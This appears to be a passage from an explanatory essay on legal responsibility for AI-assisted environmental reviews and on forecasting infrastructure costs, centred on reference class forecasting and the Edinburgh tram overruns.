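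If opponents of the copper mine sue, the court will normally look at the administrative record, the documents the Forest Service had when it made its decision. The hydrologist's letter will be in that record even if the comment tool missed her point, so her lawyers can argue that the agency failed to consider it. CommentNEPA stores its instructions, inputs and outputs, so the agency could trace how the mistake happened. But to show that an official had considered the letter, the agency would need notes from the person who checked the tool's work.

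The Supreme Court has made such lawsuits harder to win. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about a planned railway in Utah, it told judges to defer substantially to agencies' reasonable choices about the scope and detail of an environmental review. It also held that courts need not cancel an approval just because the impact statement has a flaw. A judge might therefore let the mine go ahead despite one false citation if the correct information would not have changed the decision.

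Saren expects closer scrutiny of AI-written statements, partly because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies on what laws mean. *Seven County*, however, covers deference on the factual and practical judgements that make up most of an impact statement. Judges defer on those judgements because agencies have expertise, so an agency that could not show that any expert had checked an AI draft would have a weaker claim to deference. Beveridge & Diamond caution, though, that it is not yet clear how courts will treat decisions that rely on AI.

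In May 2026, a federal court held the government constitutionally responsible for classifications made by ChatGPT. Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, describes how two staff members from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) gave ChatGPT descriptions of humanities grants and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). DOGE used the answers to cancel more than 1,400 grants. When the recipients sued, the government argued that ChatGPT had only provided context. The court held that the classifications were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes" because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. It ruled the cancellations unconstitutional.

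The case was about free speech and equal protection, and the wording of the question was itself evidence of discrimination. A court reviewing the copper mine would ask whether the Forest Service had taken a hard look at the mine's effects. But the ruling's reasoning about responsibility should still apply, because an agency that signs an impact statement adopts what is in it. The ruling concerned the government's responsibility and did not settle whether a reviewer who missed an error should face any personal penalty.

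Responsibility could become harder to trace as companies prepare more of the documents. Acharya and colleagues expect more agencies to review statements written by project sponsors. The mining company's consultant might use an agent to draft the groundwater section, and the Forest Service might use another to check it. The company would benefit if the draft understated the danger to the spring, so the agency should ask for the survey data and have its own hydrologist examine them.

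## Forecasting the cost, time and success of projects

City councils, railway companies and development banks must decide whether to fund a project before anyone knows what it will cost. The estimate often comes from people who want the project to go ahead and who benefit if the figure is too low. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, reports average cost overruns, after inflation, of 44.7% for rail projects, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels and 20.4% for roads. Estimates had not improved over the 70 years for which he had data. Rail projects also carried an average of 51.4% fewer passengers than forecast.

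Underestimating costs and overestimating passenger numbers compound each other. The business case for Edinburgh's tram valued its benefits at 1.77 times its costs. If a project with that ratio had the average rail cost overrun and passenger shortfall, and its benefits depended on passenger numbers, the ratio would fall to about 0.6 and the project would cost more than it was worth.

### Why estimates run low

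One cause is optimism bias, the tendency to expect things to go better than experience warrants. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once belonged to a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members guessed they would need 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He had known this when he guessed but had not used it. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

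Sponsors also understate costs on purpose, which Flyvbjerg calls strategic misrepresentation. Cities compete for national funds, and a city that submits an honest estimate can lose to one that understates its costs.

Other overruns happen because the project changes. A council adds a station, or a crew finds an unmapped sewer. The way funders choose projects can also produce overruns. If two routes would each cost £100 million, and each estimate is equally likely to be £90 million or £110 million, a council that picks the route with the lower estimate will start from £90 million three times out of four. It will usually overspend even though its estimators are honest and right on average.

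Project teams normally allow for risk by listing what might go wrong and giving each item a probability and a range of costs. A computer then simulates the project thousands of times. If the cost is £120 million or less in 80% of the runs, the P80 estimate is £120 million. The probabilities are people's judgements, so if they are optimistic, the P80 will be too low, even though it looks objective.

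### A forecast from ten finished projects

Reference class forecasting starts from what happened to similar projects. Say a city estimates that a tram line will cost £200 million. An analyst finds ten finished lines and ranks their overruns, after inflation:

−5%, 0%, 8%, 15%, 22%, 30%, 38%, 50%, 75%, 140%.

If the city will accept a 20% risk of exceeding its budget, the analyst finds the overrun that eight of the ten lines stayed within. That overrun is 50%, so the budget becomes £300 million. If the city will accept a 50% risk, the increase (or "uplift") is 22% and the budget is £244 million.

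Ten projects are too few for much precision. An eleventh line from the same population is equally likely to take any of eleven places in the ranking, and three of those places are above the eighth line. The chance of exceeding £300 million is 3 in 11, or 27%, rather than the 20% the city thought it was accepting. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2018) suggests starting with at least 20 to 30 projects.

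Flyvbjerg considers the uplift that leaves a 50% chance of overrun suitable for a funder with many projects, because savings on some can pay for overruns on others. But a few very large overruns usually pull the average above the midpoint, so such a funder should budget for the average. In the example the average is 37%, so a funder who built ten such lines with £244 million for each would set aside £2.44 billion and spend about £2.75 billion. In Flyvbjerg's own figures, the average overrun is 44.7% for rail, against a midpoint of 40%, and 20.4% for roads, against 15%.

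The forecast also depends on which projects the analyst includes. A sponsor who dropped the two worst lines as freak events could claim that a 38% uplift was enough, since seven of the remaining eight stayed within it. According to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), choosing the class "involves both art and science". Analysts can limit the temptation to leave out bad cases by writing down their rule for including projects before they look at the overruns.

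### The Edinburgh tram

In 2004 Britain's Department for Transport adopted uplifts, which are percentages added to a project's estimated cost to correct for optimism. Flyvbjerg had calculated them with the consultancy Cowi in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004). For rail projects, the uplift was 40% if planners accepted a 50% risk of overrun, 57% for a 20% risk and 68% for a 10% risk. That October the engineering firm Arup applied the uplifts to Line 2 of a planned Edinburgh tram network, a project promoted by tie, a company the city council owned. Flyvbjerg describes this as their first recorded use.

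The final costs below come from the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Findings in Fact and Recommendations*. The Inquiry, led by the judge Lord Hardie, reported in 2023.

| Date of estimate | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Line 2, tie's estimate | £320m |
| 2004 | Line 2, Arup's figure at 50% risk | £357m |
| 2004 | Line 2, Arup's figure at 20% risk | £400m |
| December 2007 | Airport to Newhaven, final business case | £498m |
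| May 2008 | Airport to Newhaven, budget at contract signature | £512m |
| After opening in 2014 | Airport to York Place, a shorter line | £836m |
| After opening in 2014 | Airport to Newhaven, with the planned cost of the extension | More than £1,043m |

The 2004 figures cover only Line 2, so they are not comparable with the cost of the line the city built. The 2007 business case, which is a fairer test, had a base cost of £449 million and added £49 million for risk. With the rail uplifts, the budget would have been £629 million at a 50% risk of overrun and £705 million at a 20% risk. The council and the Scottish government had £545 million, only 21% more than the base cost. Judging by earlier rail projects, the tram was more likely than not to exceed its funding. But tie presented £498 million as a P90 estimate, meaning that the project had a 90% chance of costing no more than that.

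The corrected forecast would have been much closer to the actual cost than tie's, but even £705 million is less than the shorter line actually cost. The gap somewhat overstates the error, because the uplifts exclude inflation and the Inquiry's total includes some borrowing costs.

Flyvbjerg and Budzier give the overrun as 52% in real terms, which would be within the 57% uplift and fairly ordinary for a railway. That figure probably understates the overrun. It matches the rise from the £512 million budget to the £777 million that the council reported in 2017, with no adjustment for inflation. The £777 million left out some costs and paid for a line that stopped short of Newhaven.

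The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Risk and optimism bias* shows how tie avoided the larger uplifts. In a 2005 draft of the business case, tie used an older table and classed the tram as "standard civil engineering", a category based on three road projects. The available money could cover the 44% uplift for that class, but not the 57% for rail or the 66% that the older table gave for "non-standard" projects. A former risk manager at tie told the Inquiry that the non-standard allowance "would just compromise the deliverability of the system". The company then argued that good management had reduced the 44% to 24%, and by the final business case it had removed the allowance for optimism.

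In tie's defence, the official guidance was weak. By 2007 it let sponsors late in a project add only the average expected cost of the listed risks plus 6%. The company said its allowance was larger than this, but Flyvbjerg and Budzier found that tie had allowed £51.6 million for the two phases then planned, less than the £72.6 million given by the official formula. Neither sum would have come close to covering the overrun.

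### Baselines, samples and causes

Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) argue in *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era* that the "planning fallacy", Kahneman's term for overly optimistic plans, does not adequately explain cost overruns. They disagree with Flyvbjerg about what causes overruns, how to measure them and which projects to count.

The size of an overrun depends on the estimate an analyst starts from. Edinburgh's line to Newhaven cost £1,043 million by the Inquiry's figure, which is 115% more than tie's 2005 estimate, 109% more than the 2007 estimate and 91% more than the funding. Early estimates often describe a project that nobody ends up building, so measuring from them counts changes of plan as errors. Flyvbjerg measures from the decision to build, which excludes earlier changes but not later ones. He and Budzier acknowledge that official guidance confused the two baselines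 by applying overruns measured from the final decision to estimates made at an earlier stage.

The samples were also small, with 46 projects behind the 2004 rail uplifts. Flyvbjerg and Budzier found a lower 40th percentile and a higher 80th in a larger set, so the original uplifts had understated the risk of a bad overrun. They advise against a separate class for light rail, because its overruns are statistically similar to those of other railways and a narrower class would discard useful data. Lord Hardie nevertheless recommended that the guidance refer specifically to light rail, according to The Edinburgh Reporter's *Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2023). Flyvbjerg and Budzier had only 63 light rail projects, which could easily be too few to reveal a real difference.

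Flyvbjerg argues that if poor data or poor models caused the errors in forecasts, the errors would average about zero and shrink over the decades, and they do neither. This is a good argument against random error, but it doesn't establish optimism or deceit. The council choosing between two routes would overspend on average even without optimism or deceit, and changes of scope usually add costs. His stronger evidence for deceit comes from interviews in which project managers confirmed they were under pressure to make projects look good.

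The Edinburgh project gives each side some support. The Inquiry found that tie's risk estimates were optimistic, but it blamed the failure on tie's inability to carry out its plan to finish the designs and move underground pipes and cables before the main construction. In one 700-metre stretch, 302 pipes, cables and other utilities were still in the way after a contractor had supposedly cleared it. A witness to a House of Commons committee also gave several causes for another British railway project's problems, including immature designs, missing consents and an optimistic original estimate.

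A reference class forecast can work even when people disagree about what causes cost overruns, because the completed projects it draws on also had incomplete designs and hidden pipes. But a council needs to know the cause to choose a remedy. If incomplete designs are the main problem, it should delay the contract until they are ready, since a bigger budget would cover the extra costs without preventing them.

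### Forecasting each activity in a schedule

A reference class gives one correction for a whole project. Newer machine-learning tools use past schedules to forecast the delay to each activity in a project, such as laying a cable or testing a signal. The best-known example in these trials is software from the British startup nPlan that estimates a range of durations for each activity and a range of completion dates for the project.

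To forecast a project's completion date from its activities, software has to estimate how likely each activity is to be delayed and how likely the activities are to be delayed together. Suppose ten teams each have an 80% chance of finishing on time, and the line cannot open until all of them have finished. If their delays are independent, the chance of opening on time is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If the same storm would delay all ten, the chance is closer to 80%.

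Network Rail (2020), which owns and runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, announced that it would use nPlan across its projects. It had tested the software on two of them, the Great Western Main Line and a signalling project between Salisbury and Exeter, which together cost over £3 billion. The claimed results are as follows:

| Claim | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Possible cost savings of up to £30 million | Whether anyone could have made the savings; the sum is about 1% of the projects' cost |
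| 75% accuracy in forecasting activities | How close a forecast had to be to count as accurate, and how well the planners' own dates did |
| The Great Western completion date fell within the forecast range | How wide the range was |

The first claim appears in Global Railway Review's *Machine learning technology to transform delivery of major rail projects in UK*, and the other two in a customer case study, *Network Rail improves project forecasting and reduces overruns with nPlan*. The case study describes the £30 million as "hidden risks" that the software found, not as money saved. All of these accounts come from the customer, the vendor or outlets repeating their claims, so none is an independent evaluation.

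It is also unclear whether the forecasts were made before the results were known. nPlan says that Network Rail tried the software on data from the Great Western project, which modernised the line in the 2010s. As with the weather models, a test on old data is fair only if the software has no access to the results or to later versions of the schedule.

In a more convincing trial, researchers would give the software's and the planners' forecasts to an auditor and wait for the projects to finish. The auditor could then compare the software's errors with the planners' and with those of a simple rule, such as adding the average delay of similar projects. The simple rule matters because even assuming that every project would run late might be enough to beat the planners. The trial should also include unfamiliar kinds of work, where past schedules could be a poor guide.

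### Predicting the success of aid projects

Development banks could use the same methods to predict which projects will succeed. The World Bank, for example, rates finished projects on a six-point scale from highly unsatisfactory to highly satisfactory, so a machine-learning or language model could learn to predict the rating from project documents.

As with the poaching maps, overall accuracy would be a poor guide. If 80 of 100 projects end with a satisfactory rating, someone who predicts success every time is right 80% of the time. A model that flags 20 projects as likely to fail, 11 of which do, is right 82% of the time. But 55% of its flagged projects fail, compared with 11% of the rest, which would be very useful to a manager with time to visit only 20 projects.

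Ratings are a weaker measure of success than a final cost. Evaluators judge a project largely against its own objectives, so a team can earn a good rating by promising little. Evaluators also rely partly on the team's account of what happened, so a language model trained on these documents might learn to recognise confident writing rather than good projects. A model that reads progress reports from a project's last year has an easier task, because by then the staff already know how the project is going. A prediction is useful only if it comes while the bank can still change the design or refuse the loan.

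### What a forecast changes

People can also ignore a good forecast. Arup warned in 2004 that tie's uplift might be too low. Transport Scotland, the national transport agency, later called a 12% risk allowance optimistic, but tie defended it. When someone suggested adding £25 million for design changes, a senior manager at tie replied that there were alarm bells "all over the place".

Early in 2008 the contractors' prices rose. To keep the total at £498 million, tie cut its risk allowance from £49 million to about £30 million, although the contractors had not taken over the risks. tie's risk manager objected in writing. In May, after the contract was signed, he made another cut, as instructed. He replaced formulas in the risk spreadsheet with typed numbers and told colleagues that this would help "get the final result past CEC" (the City of Edinburgh Council).

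That last cut was only £1.3 million, and the Inquiry accepted that even an honest allowance would have been far too small. But it thought that councillors who understood the risk might have renegotiated the contract or planned a smaller scheme. Even an inaccurate forecast would have been useful if it had led them to reconsider the project.

Raising the budget creates a different problem because, as Flyvbjerg told the Inquiry, "if the money is there, it's going to be spent". In the earlier example, the city could give the project manager £244 million and hold back the other £56 million until she explains why she needs it. It could also share savings and overruns with the contractor, so that both lose money when costs rise.

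Reference class forecasts are hard to evaluate because contractors may spend a larger budget simply because it is available. Edinburgh later commissioned Oxford Global Projects' *Reference Class Forecast for the York Place to Newhaven Project*, prepared under Flyvbjerg's supervision, for its tram extension. If a project finishes just within an increased budget, the forecast may have been right, or the contractors may have used up the allowance. Comparing the final cost per kilometre with that of similar lines would help show which happened.

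Sponsors can adapt to the method as well. If a city knows that its funder will add 50% to any estimate and reject any total above £270 million, it can submit £180 million for a line it expects to cost £200 million. Past overruns would then understate future ones, because the new estimates would start from a lower base. An independent estimate of the base cost is a better defence than a larger uplift, which would encourage sponsors to understate their costs even more.

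### Who signs and who can object

In Edinburgh, tie wrote the business case and council officials summarised it for the councillors, who approved it by a majority on 20 December 2007. The councillors let the council's chief executive authorise the contracts if the price and terms matched the business case. Scottish ministers provided £500 million of the funding. The councillors were responsible for the decision, but they depended on tie's figures and on officials who had not properly tested those figures.

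Several reviewers examined the project, and a government review team called tie's risk monitoring "impressive" and endorsed its allowance. Flyvbjerg and Budzier conclude that reviewers need good evidence more than a good process, since experts can be optimistic too. A reviewer who asked for the overruns of earlier rail projects would have seen that tie's P90 allowance was 15%, while the official data indicated about 70%. The business case also stated that Transport Scotland had agreed to leave out an allowance for optimism. The Inquiry found no record of this agreement and concluded that the statement was misleading.

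Lord Hardie recommended that outside experts review the risks of future light rail projects and report directly to the owner, early enough for the owner to refuse to sign. He also wanted the government to update its reference classes at least every five years. He said ministers should consider making people who knowingly submit misleading reports liable for damages, and creating a criminal offence that would not require proof of intent.

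Penalties could make sponsors more honest, but an offence that doesn't require intent might also punish people for bad luck, or lead them to overwhelm councillors with lists of every conceivable risk. An auditor cannot tell from an overrun alone that a forecast was manipulated, and would also need the original list of comparable projects, the reasons for leaving any out, and a record of who changed the allowance and why.
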